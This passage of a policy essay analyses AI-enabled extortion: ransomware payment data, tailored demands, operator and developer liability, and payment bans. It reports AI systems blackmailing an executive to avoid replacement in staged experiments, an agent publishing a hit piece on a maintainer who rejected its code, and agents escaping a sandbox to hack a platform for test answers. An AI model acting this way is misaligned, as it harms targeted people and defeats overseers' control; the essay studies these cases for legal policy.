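Someone whose files are encrypted may have to pay to keep working, but a blackmailer offers only silence. The nearest comparison is therefore Coveware's payment rate for data theft alone, which was a record low. The rate rose slightly in the next quarter, which Coveware treats as normal variation. But Coveware's clients have professional advice and are usually companies that must tell regulators about a theft whether or not they pay. An employee hiding an affair has no advisers and no duty to disclose, and might pay far more readily.

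Victims also seem to learn. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces five campaigns by a gang called CL0P, each of which exploited a flaw in one widely used product to steal from many organisations at once. Coveware estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid in 2021, close to 20 per cent in early 2023 and about 2.5 per cent in a much larger campaign a few months later. It recorded no payments in 2024. In 2025 few victims even replied, although the stolen data was sensitive and they couldn't easily work out what CL0P had taken.

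A low payment rate can still bring in more money if the extorter attacks enough targets. Coveware estimates that 20 to 30 organisations paid in CL0P's early 2023 campaign and 50 to 75 paid in its larger one, which hit about twenty times as many targets. Income per target still fell unless the average payment rose about eightfold.

GuidePoint's figures give a rough estimate of income per target. Half of 18 clients paid an average of $240,000 in the third quarter of 2025, or $120,000 per client attacked. A year later, about six of 29 paid an average of $321,000, or $66,000 per client attacked. The average payment was a third larger, but the criminals earned 45 per cent less per target. The sample is tiny, but Chainalysis's totals show a similar decline. Payments fell by 8 per cent in 2025 while the number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by about 50 per cent, so income per claimed attack fell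 by nearly two-fifths, assuming the gangs didn't exaggerate more than before.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of AI. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, and cheaper attacks may well have let gangs reach organisations that were never likely to pay.

### Tailored demands

Agents could also raise the amount that each willing target pays. Suppose that an operator has secrets about five people and can either ask all of them for the same sum or set a separate demand for each:

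| Most the target would pay | Paid under a fixed demand of $300 | Paid under a tailored demand |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $50 |
| $100 | $0 | $100 |
| $150 | $0 | $150 |
| $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $400 | $300 | $400 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,000** |

No other fixed price brings in more than $600. Tailoring the price to each target adds $400 and raises the number of targets who pay from two to five, but it depends on good estimates of what each would pay. If the agent asks too much of the people who would have paid $150 and $300, and both refuse, it collects $550, less than the fixed price would have brought in.

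Bargaining can correct such mistakes, but it takes human negotiators time. Meurs and colleagues argue in their 2025 study that this is why gangs used to treat small and large victims differently. Gangs asked small victims for a low fixed sum without negotiating, and opened with a high demand only where the expected payment justified the effort. The result is what the researchers call a pricing paradox, in which victims pay more often after high demands and large discounts than after low fixed demands. They attribute it mainly to selection, because victims who stay to the end of a negotiation were more likely to pay in the first place.

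Their figures on 237 published negotiations between gangs and victims give a baseline for any claim about AI negotiators:

| Messages exchanged | Negotiations | Victims who got a discount | Victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 45% |

An agent could exchange a hundred messages with somebody over $50, which wouldn't be worth any human gang's time. Victims who mean to pay have a reason to keep writing, while those who have restored their files can stop after the first message, so it doesn't follow that nearly half of the people in such exchanges would pay. Among the 481 recorded attacks, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment.

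Flexibility on price seems to help extorters get paid. LockBit's discounts averaged only 8 per cent across 45 negotiations, and 7 per cent of those victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22 to 41 per cent, and roughly a third of their victims paid. The gangs differed in other ways too, so the discounts may not explain the whole gap. After a certain point, the size of the discount mattered less than keeping the negotiation going.

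Picking rich targets is a poor strategy for human gangs. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to large companies cost much more to carry out than average and lead to payment less often, despite the higher demands. AI agents would make these attacks cheaper but wouldn't make the companies more willing to pay. The agent that advised the hackers in the Israeli case in November 2026 could estimate what the company could afford, but a company that can afford to pay may still doubt that the hackers will keep quiet afterward.

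Tailoring may even undermine the promise. A target who pays $400 has shown the operator that a demand of $400 works, and an agent can record this and make another demand at no extra cost. A careful target would therefore offer less the first time, or try to look poorer than they appear in the files.

### Measuring income per target

The right measure is the total an operator collects, including repeat payments, divided by the number of people who received a demand. The average payment is misleading because it leaves out people who refused to pay.

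Seized records would be the best source of evidence. Police who took over LockBit's systems could see failures as well as successes. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that of 194 affiliates (the criminals who used LockBit's tools), 119 had negotiated with victims, and 39 of those appear never to have received a ransom. If investigators had similar records from a gang that switched from human negotiators to AI agents, they could compare its income per target before and after the switch, provided that it kept attacking the same kind of victim.

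Researchers could separate the causes with an experiment that gives volunteers real money and an invented secret, and takes away part of the money if the secret comes out. Some volunteers would bargain with a person and others with an AI agent. The researchers could also vary whether the demand was fixed or tailored, whether exposure after a refusal was truly automatic, and how many rivals held the secret. Volunteers wouldn't feel shame about an invented secret, so the experiment would be better at measuring whether they believed the threats and promises than at predicting how much real targets would pay.

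In the five-person example, a fixed demand earns $120 per target and tailored demands earn $200. If distrust of agents made 40 per cent of otherwise willing targets refuse, evenly across rich and poor, tailored demands would also earn only $120. CL0P's payment rate fell further, by about 90 per cent in little more than two years, but its victims were companies that could learn from one another's experience, which people with a private secret mostly can't do.

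## Who is liable when an AI agent makes the threat

Punishment, like refusals, can make extortion unprofitable, but a court can punish only someone the law connects to the demand. In the mailbox case, the connection is obvious because the administrator wrote to the employee. When an agent writes the message, the connection depends on what its operator asked for and what the operator knew.

### Where criminal intent runs out

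Section 875(d), the Model Penal Code and the English offence all require purpose or intent, so carelessness isn't enough for a conviction. Suppose employees at three companies each receive a demand over an affair from an AI agent with access to their company's email.

At one company, the administrator told the agent to find secrets and charge for keeping them quiet. The administrator committed blackmail, even if they never read the message or knew the employee's name. Courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through someone who doesn't understand what is happening, such as a child sent to collect the money. Using an AI agent is no better an excuse, so the criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations in 2025 would have no defence on this point.

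At another company, the administrator told the agent to raise revenue from the mail archive, perhaps expecting it to find unpaid invoices, and the agent turned to blackmail. An administrator who knew nothing about the demand would lack the required intent. One who knew that the first payment came from blackmail and left the agent running would be easier to convict, because a jury could infer that the administrator wanted the later payments too.

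Liability is hard to settle when an administrator sees $10,000 arrive from an employee's personal account and asks no questions. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Model Penal Code requires purpose, which is harder to prove. An operator who never reads the agent's reports therefore faces a lower risk of prosecution than one who reads them all.

At the last company, the agent's only task was to sort invoices, and it threatened an employee who was about to replace it. No person wanted the threat, but the law professor Salib (2025) argues in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that an agent's conduct can still look intentional. In a simulation, GPT-4.5 reasoned that its best move was to exploit an executive's "sensitive personal situation", then wrote the message. Salib says any court would call this intent if a human had written it. He isn't claiming that AI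 systems have real intentions, and he accepts that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. Even if a court agreed with him, there would be no person for it to sentence.

An AI agent's demand to cancel its replacement may also fall outside extortion law, because the Model Penal Code's extortion section requires a demand for property. Broader laws in 33 American jurisdictions might cover it if there were a defendant to prosecute.

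### Blackmail in a staged company

Salib's example comes from experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an email agent at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without approval. The mail revealed that Kyle, an executive, was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that afternoon, but nobody told the models to threaten him.

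In one version, Alex's instructions set a goal of serving American interests, and the company was moving away from that goal. In another, Alex had no set goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which each model used blackmail, with averages calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Model | Replacement and a conflicting goal | Replacement only |
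|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of all 16** | **62%** | **33%** |

Whether GPT-4.1 made threats depended on the goal in its instructions. Claude Opus 4's threats hardly depended on one, so its runs are the closest evidence of threats that an operator's goal doesn't explain. To justify their threats in those runs, some models said they distrusted Kyle's assurance that the new system had the same priorities, and others cited an invented rule that permitted self-preservation.

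Neither version gave Alex a revenue target. The closest test gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals and a chance to leak documents to a competitor. It leaked them in 9 per cent of runs when its goal was practical results and 84 per cent when it was individual autonomy. An ordinary business goal may therefore be less dangerous than a cause, although leaking isn't blackmail and the test covered only one model.

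Critics can fairly call the scenario contrived, and much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic itself. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board was unreachable and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of the Claude models misbehave more often. The affair and the replacement appeared close together, which may have encouraged models to use the affair to stop the replacement.

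The 96 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often office agents would blackmail anybody. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. If they again ran each model 100 times, there were 1,600 runs without blackmail, which is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 500. At that rate, there would be 2,000 threats across a million mailboxes.

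The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5 per cent of those where it called it an evaluation. Anthropic infers that the tests may understate the danger. But the model might have been more likely to call the situation real when it was already heading towards blackmail, so the figures don't show that believing it was real caused the blackmail.

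Newer results look better. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated Anthropic's blackmail scenario in June 2026. The models refused, or reached their output limit partway through what read like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic's has been on the internet since 2025, and a model that has learned to refuse in that scenario might still threaten someone in an unfamiliar one.

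### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In one of Anthropic's runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 sent Kyle's wife a fake "automated alert" about his affair to distract him from replacing the model. This wasn't blackmail, because the model made no demand that Kyle could meet in exchange for its silence. In February 2026, an agent outside any experiment put similar pressure on Scott Shambaugh.

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. When Shambaugh rejected it, the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

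In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), Shambaugh calls the agent's 1,100-word post about him defamatory and reconstructs the agent's activity. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, which he takes as good evidence that it was acting autonomously.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment". Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent sent messages about comments on its code, the operator had usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions were not to "stand down" or let people intimidate it, but also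 not to be offensive or leak private information. They did not mention attacking anyone.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. He can't check the operator's account, because nobody has published logs beyond the agent's public activity.

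He thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. But the agent had already published the post, and it did not ask for money or offer to stay silent. Blackmail requires a threat of harm that the target can still avoid. If the agent had privately threatened to publish the post unless he accepted the code, that would have been a coercive threat, though not a demand for money. Defamation is the more natural claim if the post contained damaging falsehoods.

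Who directed the attack matters a great deal for liability, although Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think because harassment that takes little effort and agents that attack critics on their own are both worrying. An operator who ordered the post would be responsible for it under ordinary rules, while one who merely ignored the agent might be negligent at most.

### Making the operator answer for the agent

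One remedy is to treat an agent's acts as its operator's, much as employers are liable for many wrongs that employees commit at work. Operators would then gain nothing by ignoring what their agents do. An operator chooses the agent's goal, keeps any money it obtains and can switch it off. A comment from Rathbun's account argued that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding to its instructions. But Rathbun's operator left it running for six days after the attack and has never explained why.

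The best objection to holding operators liable is that they would pay for conduct nobody could have predicted. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) notes that the law usually holds people responsible for what they should have known to avoid. Hadfield expects courts to struggle when an agent does something "alien" in pursuit of a general instruction, and thinks legislatures will need clear rules if they want the operator to pay. This is a much stronger argument against prison than against compensation. A company that received $10,000 through its agent's blackmail should return the money whether or not it foresaw the demand.

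Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, the rule covers civil actions, so it doesn't help prosecutors. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted".

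The section removes a defense but doesn't create a duty. An employee who sued over an agent's demand would still need grounds for the claim, such as California's general rule that people must pay for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The company could still dispute what caused the harm, argue that someone else was at fault, or argue that blackmail by an invoice-sorting agent was unforeseeable. The last argument has been harder to make since Anthropic published its experiments.

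### Making the developer pay

Developers are easier to find than many operators, usually have more money, and can change a model for all its users at once. The law could hold developers liable only when they have been careless (negligence) or whenever their product causes harm (strict liability).

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents 5,000 threats that would each do $500 of harm. It prevents $2.5 million of harm, so a court that knew the figures should find a developer negligent for leaving it out. If the developer installs the safeguard and another 5,000 threats still get through, the targets bear the resulting $2.5 million of harm under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

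Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide how much care was enough, and developers have a reason to look for cheaper safeguards that no court has thought of. The main argument against it is that developers would also pay for crimes committed by customers who had deceived them. To limit that risk, developers might withdraw agents from harmless work such as sorting mail, because they can't charge for the full benefit of that work.

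The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) imposes liability without fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written it into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, which makes this directive more important, according to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*.

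But the directive excludes most of the harm blackmail causes. Under its text, purely economic losses and privacy infringements should not by themselves lead to liability. The employee therefore couldn't use it to recover the $10,000, or to claim for the exposure of the affair alone. An employee with a medically certified psychological injury might have a claim, but would also have to show that the agent was defective. Reed Smith reports that courts may presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which could help. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

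A lawsuit in California may show how far a developer's duties extend under American state law. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test they were taking. The incident is evidence that agents will break the law to pursue a goal that somebody else set, although these agents threatened nobody.

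California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

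Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in this case, so a ruling against it wouldn't settle what a developer owes when a customer runs the agent. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and answering subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If liability depends on what a company knew, such records become evidence, and keeping fewer logs can protect the company. Strict liability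 weakens that incentive because the company is liable regardless of what it knew.

### Building agents to obey the law

Developers could also build agents that refuse to break the law for anyone. This safeguard would work even if nobody could identify the operator, since it doesn't rely on the operator's fear of punishment.

A ban on blackmail is hard to build into an AI agent, because an agent that checked each act separately would find nothing illegal. The agent would also have to allow honest claims, such as a shopkeeper's demand for payment from a thief. Instructions aren't reliable. In an Anthropic experiment, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate only from 96 to 37 per cent. Training may work better, but an operator who downloads a model can retrain it to disregard the law.

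Salib suggests that the law could place duties on AI systems themselves, as it does on corporations. Hadfield also considers letting people sue agents directly and requiring agents to hold enough assets to pay. A blackmailed employee could then collect from the agent if its operator disappeared.

It is less clear that such penalties would deter an agent. A fine would deter an agent only if losing money got in the way of its goal. Shutting the agent down would stop it, but the prospect of replacement led most of Anthropic's models to blackmail.

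### Registering agents

Hadfield's main proposal is to require AI agents that do business online to register, require those dealing with them to check their registration, and make a named person or company legally responsible for each agent. Workers have to show identification and companies have to name someone others can sue, but an agent can start trading without doing either. She argues that when tracing an operator is expensive, people enforce the rules less often, so the rules deter less.

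Shambaugh also wants platforms to require operators to be traceable. If GitHub, the site where Rathbun proposed its code, had required registration, Shambaugh would probably have known whom to sue. Hadfield acknowledges that a register would need a definition of what counts as one agent, since software can be copied, or disappear and reappear elsewhere.

A larger problem is that criminals won't register. A seller can refuse to trade with an unregistered agent, but an employee can't safely ignore a blackmail message that gives details of their affair just because it lacks a registration number. Registration is therefore most useful against businesses and hobbyists whose agents misbehave, though it would take away some of their privacy. It could also hinder criminals if email services and other platforms could tell agents from people and closed unregistered agents' accounts.

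### Whom a penalty can reach

A penalty deters an operator only to the extent that the operator expects to suffer it. Suppose an operator sends 10,000 demands for $50 and half the targets pay, for a total of $250,000. Ignoring other costs, the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction has to exceed that sum:

| Chance of conviction | Penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $500,000 |
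| 1 in 100 | $25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.5 billion |

The top row could describe a local business whose name is on the agent's account. An anonymous operator abroad more likely belongs in a lower row, where the necessary fine is more than almost anyone could pay. Longer prison sentences could replace part of the fine, but sentences can't increase ten-thousandfold.

Making operators liable for their agents would do the most good where an ordinary company sets a careless goal. The company has an address and assets, and liability would give it a reason to supervise the agent. This rule would do little about a foreign gang that orders extortion, which is already a crime.

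For such gangs, liability would have to fall on someone else whom the courts can reach and who could have prevented the harm. One candidate is a company that runs models on its own servers, since it can close accounts and may see the demands being written. But Rathbun's operator switched among several providers, so no single company could see all of the activity. FulcrumSec said it had used a victim's stolen account key. A provider could miss such an operator without being careless, and making it pay would then compensate the target but do little to prevent the harm.

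A court may also have jurisdiction over a developer that releases a model for download, but the developer can't recall the copies. If the law put heavy penalties only on companies that host models, some operators would switch to downloaded models, where no provider can read the messages or close the account.

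## Banning or reporting payments

When the courts can't reach an agent's operator or any company behind it, the law can still regulate the target. England tried this in 1601, when Parliament made it a felony to pay or receive "any money, corn, cattle or other consideration, commonly called black-mail" in return for protection. The penalty for both payer and recipient was death. Ginsburg and Shechtman connect the act with bands of Scottish raiders who kidnapped and robbed people in the northern English counties. Scotland had already made paying "blak meill" a crime in 1587.

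This was protection money backed by a threat of violence, so it was extortion in the narrow sense. Parliament repealed the act in 1827, according to Wikipedia's *List of acts of the Parliament of England from 1601*. Since then, English blackmail law has punished the person who makes the demand but not the payer.

### Why targets pay too often

A farmer who paid the raiders kept his own cattle but helped to fund raids on his neighbours. The British Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) applies the same reasoning to computer crime. Paying a ransom makes the crime more lucrative and more widespread, even though it may look like a necessary evil to the victim.

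Suppose exposure would cost a target $50,000, an extorter demands $20,000, and paying guarantees silence. Paying saves the target $30,000. If the extorter spends some of the money on new attacks that cost other people $40,000, the payment leaves potential targets as a group $10,000 worse off. The target pays anyway because other people bear the $40,000.

Potential targets might all prefer a rule under which nobody pays. But a target's promise to refuse isn't believable by itself, because once the threat arrives, paying is still better for the target than exposure. A ban could make the promise believable by making payment worse than exposure. The target would then benefit from being bound to refuse, much as Ellsberg's threatener benefits from being bound to carry out the threat. The Home Office calls its proposed ban a "public and binding commitment", and expects criminals to avoid organisations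 they know will not pay.

### What the penalty has to outweigh

Adding a penalty to the earlier formula for what silence is worth, a target will pay when

**harm of exposure × (chance of exposure after refusing − chance of exposure after paying) > demand + expected penalty**

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the payment. In the example, silence is worth $50,000 and the demand is $20,000, so the expected penalty has to exceed $30,000 to deter payment.

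Doubt about the extorter's promise lowers that figure. If the target expects an 80 per cent chance of exposure after refusing and 30 per cent after paying, paying is worth only $25,000 to the target, and an expected penalty of just over $5,000 is enough to deter it. If the chance after paying is 50 per cent, paying is worth $15,000 and the target will refuse without any ban.

The fine itself depends heavily on who is paying. The chances of discovery here are invented:

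| Who pays | Chance of discovery | Fine needed if payment is certain to work | Fine needed if silence is worth $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital | 9 in 10 | $33,333 | $5,556 |
| A person hiding an affair | 1 in 1,000 | $30 million | $5 million |

A hospital can't easily pay in secret, because managers have to approve the payment, finance staff have to send it, and auditors may ask what it was for, whereas someone hiding an affair can pay out of savings and tell nobody. The law can also put the managers' careers at risk. One penalty the Home Office considered was a ban on sitting on a company's board.

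The extorter can also respond to a ban by asking for less. When silence is worth $25,000 to the target, an expected penalty of $6,000 blocks a demand for $20,000 but not one for $18,000. To stop the extortion altogether, the penalty has to reduce what the target will pay to less than the minimum payment that makes searching worthwhile. In the earlier example, that minimum was $4,000 when a search cost $200, and $40 when an agent did it for $2. If silence is worth $5,000 to the target, the expected penalty would have to exceed $1,000 to deter the $200 search and $4,960 to deter the $2 search.

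### The payment as a second secret

A ban on payments that covered private individuals could leave them worse off. If the employee in the mailbox case broke the law by paying $10,000, the administrator would have proof of a crime as well as an affair, and could charge for keeping quiet about both. The first payment would then increase the blackmailer's lasting power over the victim, which is what Fletcher objects to.

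A ban on paying would also weaken the guarantee of silence that Isenbergh described. An employee who had committed a crime by paying would hesitate to go to the police even after the affair came out, so the administrator would risk less by revealing it. A calm target would foresee this and be less willing to pay, which is the ban's purpose, but a frightened one might not think of it until after a second demand.

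### The law in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. Medium and large businesses will have to report attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The measures aren't yet law. The government intends to put them in a National Security Bill, and the announcement included no penalty or start date.

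Under the UK's plan, businesses will have 72 hours to report a ransomware attack and must send a second report after 28 days (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Victims will disclose payments only after making them. The plan leaves out an earlier proposal to make them declare payments beforehand, which would have let officials block money going to sanctioned criminals.

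The government won't publish a list of the infrastructure companies that the ban covers. A spokesperson didn't answer when Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Attackers can easily recognise hospitals and schools, so this problem concerns private companies. If one company in five of a certain kind is banned from paying, and attackers can't tell which, they expect to earn about a fifth less from every company of that kind. The companies under the ban then get much less protection than a public commitment would give them, while their competitors get some protection without being banned from paying.

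Australia considered banning ransomware payments but chose to require reporting instead, according to The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy*. The Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory Ransomware Payment Reporting* (2024) compared four options, none of them a ban. It rejected extending the reporting duty from payments to demands because the extra burden on business outweighed the benefit.

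Since 30 May 2025, Australian businesses with a yearly turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report a ransomware or extortion payment within 72 hours of making it. About 6.56 per cent of registered businesses meet this threshold, and they account for roughly half of all turnover. The duty also covers payments that someone else makes on a business's behalf, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Factsheet ransomware payment reporting*. Briggs (2026), in *Ransomware payment reporting is now in enforcement mode*, notes that there is no minimum, so a covered business must report even a $50 payment.

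The Cabinet Office calls the British ban the first of its kind, although North Carolina and Florida already forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransoms. North Carolina's law also forbids them to communicate with the attacker. But it describes an attacker who encrypts data and offers to decrypt it for money, so a threat only to publish data seems to fall outside the law.

American federal law relies on reporting. A 2022 act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Under the act, these duties begin when a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency takes effect. The agency published a proposed rule in 2024.

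Sanctions law in the US and Britain already prohibits some payments, whoever makes them. The US Treasury can fine a company that pays a sanctioned gang even if the company didn't know who was behind the demand, though it treats a prompt report to the authorities as a reason for leniency. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but did not open its first investigation into a suspected breach of its cyber sanctions until 2026.

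Sanctions can make a named gang less profitable. The Home Office says that American sanctions in 2019 made it harder for the Russian group Evil Corp to collect ransoms. Some of its members then switched to ransomware from other gangs, including LockBit, which made it harder for victims to tell who would receive the money. An employee who receives a demand from an anonymous AI agent has even less chance of finding out who would be paid.

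### Few measurements of the effect

There is little evidence that a ban reduces attacks. The Home Office says data from the LockBit investigation confirmed that criminals find attacks without payment unattractive, but its consultation paper gives no figures. In the public consultation, 72 per cent of respondents supported the ban and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered, according to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). About 230 people and organisations chose to respond, and they were giving opinions on a law that Britain had never tried.

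Researchers could compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida with attacks in similar states, before and after the bans. They would need to use the gangs' own records to count attacks where possible, because a ban gives victims a reason to hide attacks. Even then, the comparison might not show whether bans deter attacks, because gangs that pick victims opportunistically may not know about either law.

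Australia has produced the best new figures on payments, though they don't measure the effect of its duty to report them. In the duty's first eight months, 75 businesses reported paying, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). Critical infrastructure operators made another 19 reports. Seven to 13 businesses paid each month. There is no count from before the duty began. Officials expect the numbers to rise as more businesses learn about it, so an increase wouldn't show that more were paying.

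Many payments may still go unreported. The Department of Home Affairs cites a 2023 survey of 500 Australian businesses, in which 280 had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous five years and 75 per cent of those had paid. That is 210 payers, or about 42 a year. It is hard to believe that all of Australia's larger businesses made only 75 payments in eight months, unless the survey greatly overstated the problem or payments have fallen steeply. The maximum fine for not reporting is A$19,800, while the average ransom in the same survey was A$1.03 million.

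Attack figures are also inconclusive. Australia's cybersecurity centre responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to June 2026, 21.6 per cent more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). But this total covers all kinds of incidents, and the centre also sent far more warnings that year, which may have uncovered more incidents.

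### Harm, concealment and displacement

Opponents of bans point out that refusing to pay can hurt people who had no say in the decision. After an attack on a pathology service in June 2024, two London hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. KNP, a British haulage group, blamed a ransomware attack for its collapse and the loss of over 700 jobs. Paying might let a hospital restore its systems and spare its patients further delay, but the attacker might also supply a key that doesn't work.

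For this reason 43 per cent of respondents to the British consultation wanted exceptions to the ban, while 40 per cent wanted none. An exception for danger to life is hard to oppose in any one case, but attackers would learn which hospitals can pay and would have a reason to make the danger worse. A government that refuses exceptions should at least pay for backups and emergency help, since it is putting one hospital's patients at risk to protect patients elsewhere.

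Penalties may also encourage concealment. One organisation told the Home Office that they "could push incidents underground", which would deprive the police of evidence. That danger is greatest where payments are already hard to see. *Mandatory ransomware reporting*, a 2025 article in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, argues, more hopefully, that if every business has to report, none has to justify its decision to do so, and victims may attract less blame.

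Attackers could also turn to victims who are still free to pay, so attacks on shops may rise as attacks on hospitals fall. A ban could still help, because the remaining victims may be poorer or better defended, but a proper evaluation would have to count both changes.

### Small demands and private people

One organisation that responded warned that if the law applied only above a threshold, criminals would keep their demands below it and make up the income with more attacks. Human gangs can do this only as fast as their staff can negotiate, and AI agents would make the problem worse by easing that limit.

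The British ban and the Australian duty cover organisations. The consultation paper also defined ransomware as malicious software. If the bill keeps that definition, the administrator's demand would fall outside it even if the victim were a hospital instead of an employee, and so would a demand from an agent that found its secrets on public web pages.

Extending a ban to everyone wouldn't help much. The operator in the earlier example sends 1,000 demands for $50 and collects from half the targets. If investigating each payer cost the police $2,000, they would spend $1 million pursuing 500 victims who had paid a total of $25,000. A rule for cryptocurrency exchanges might work better, because 500 similar payments to one address would stand out, though the operator could give every target a different address.

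Banning organisations from paying could push extorters towards individuals. Other respondents told the Home Office that attackers might pursue an organisation's senior staff personally if the rules didn't cover individuals. An attacker inside a hospital's mail system who can't get a ransom from the hospital could have an agent search the mail for managers' secrets, and demand money from each manager. Nobody would see these payments, whereas an auditor could find a ransom paid by the hospital.

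Still, the identified targets of AI-assisted extortion have so far been organisations. If the 17 victims of the criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 had been British, the planned ban would have covered the government bodies among them, but probably not the religious institutions. A ban could discourage that kind of attack even if it didn't help in the mailbox case.

### Immunity and recovered money

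For private individuals, a promise of immunity may do more than a penalty. If targets could report a demand without risking punishment for having paid, the extorter could not use the payment as a second secret to hold over them. Reports would also let the police link many small demands to the same operator. If only 2 per cent of the operator's 1,000 targets came forward, investigators would have 20 messages to compare and a case involving much more than a single $50 demand.

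Someone hiding an affair probably fears the spouse more than the police, so confidentiality matters as much as immunity. Australia restricts what officials may do with the information in a payment report. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that the country's signals intelligence agency also says it "is not a regulator" and that it shares what victims tell it only with their consent. A similar promise to individuals would need to cover letters and phone calls to their homes.

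However, immunity for reporting a payment would undermine a ban on payments by organisations, because a hospital would pay and then report to escape the penalty. Lawmakers could keep the ban for organisations, whose payments they can audit, and offer immunity only to private individuals, since most of those payments are beyond their reach to audit.

Governments can also try to recover payments. In 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a gang 75 bitcoin, and the Justice Department recovered about 64 of them a month later. Recovery punishes the extorter without punishing the target, but the work is much harder to justify for a $50 payment, unless investigators can seize a wallet that holds thousands of such payments.

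Returning recovered money to targets also raises the amount they will pay. Suppose silence is worth $25,000 to a target, and the police recover one payment in four and return it. The target can then agree to pay up to $33,333, because the expected refund is $8,333. The extorter still keeps $25,000 on average, the same as if the police recovered nothing. If targets come to count on refunds, recovery deters extorters only to the extent that the state keeps the money or spends it on something else, such as helping victims who refused to pay.

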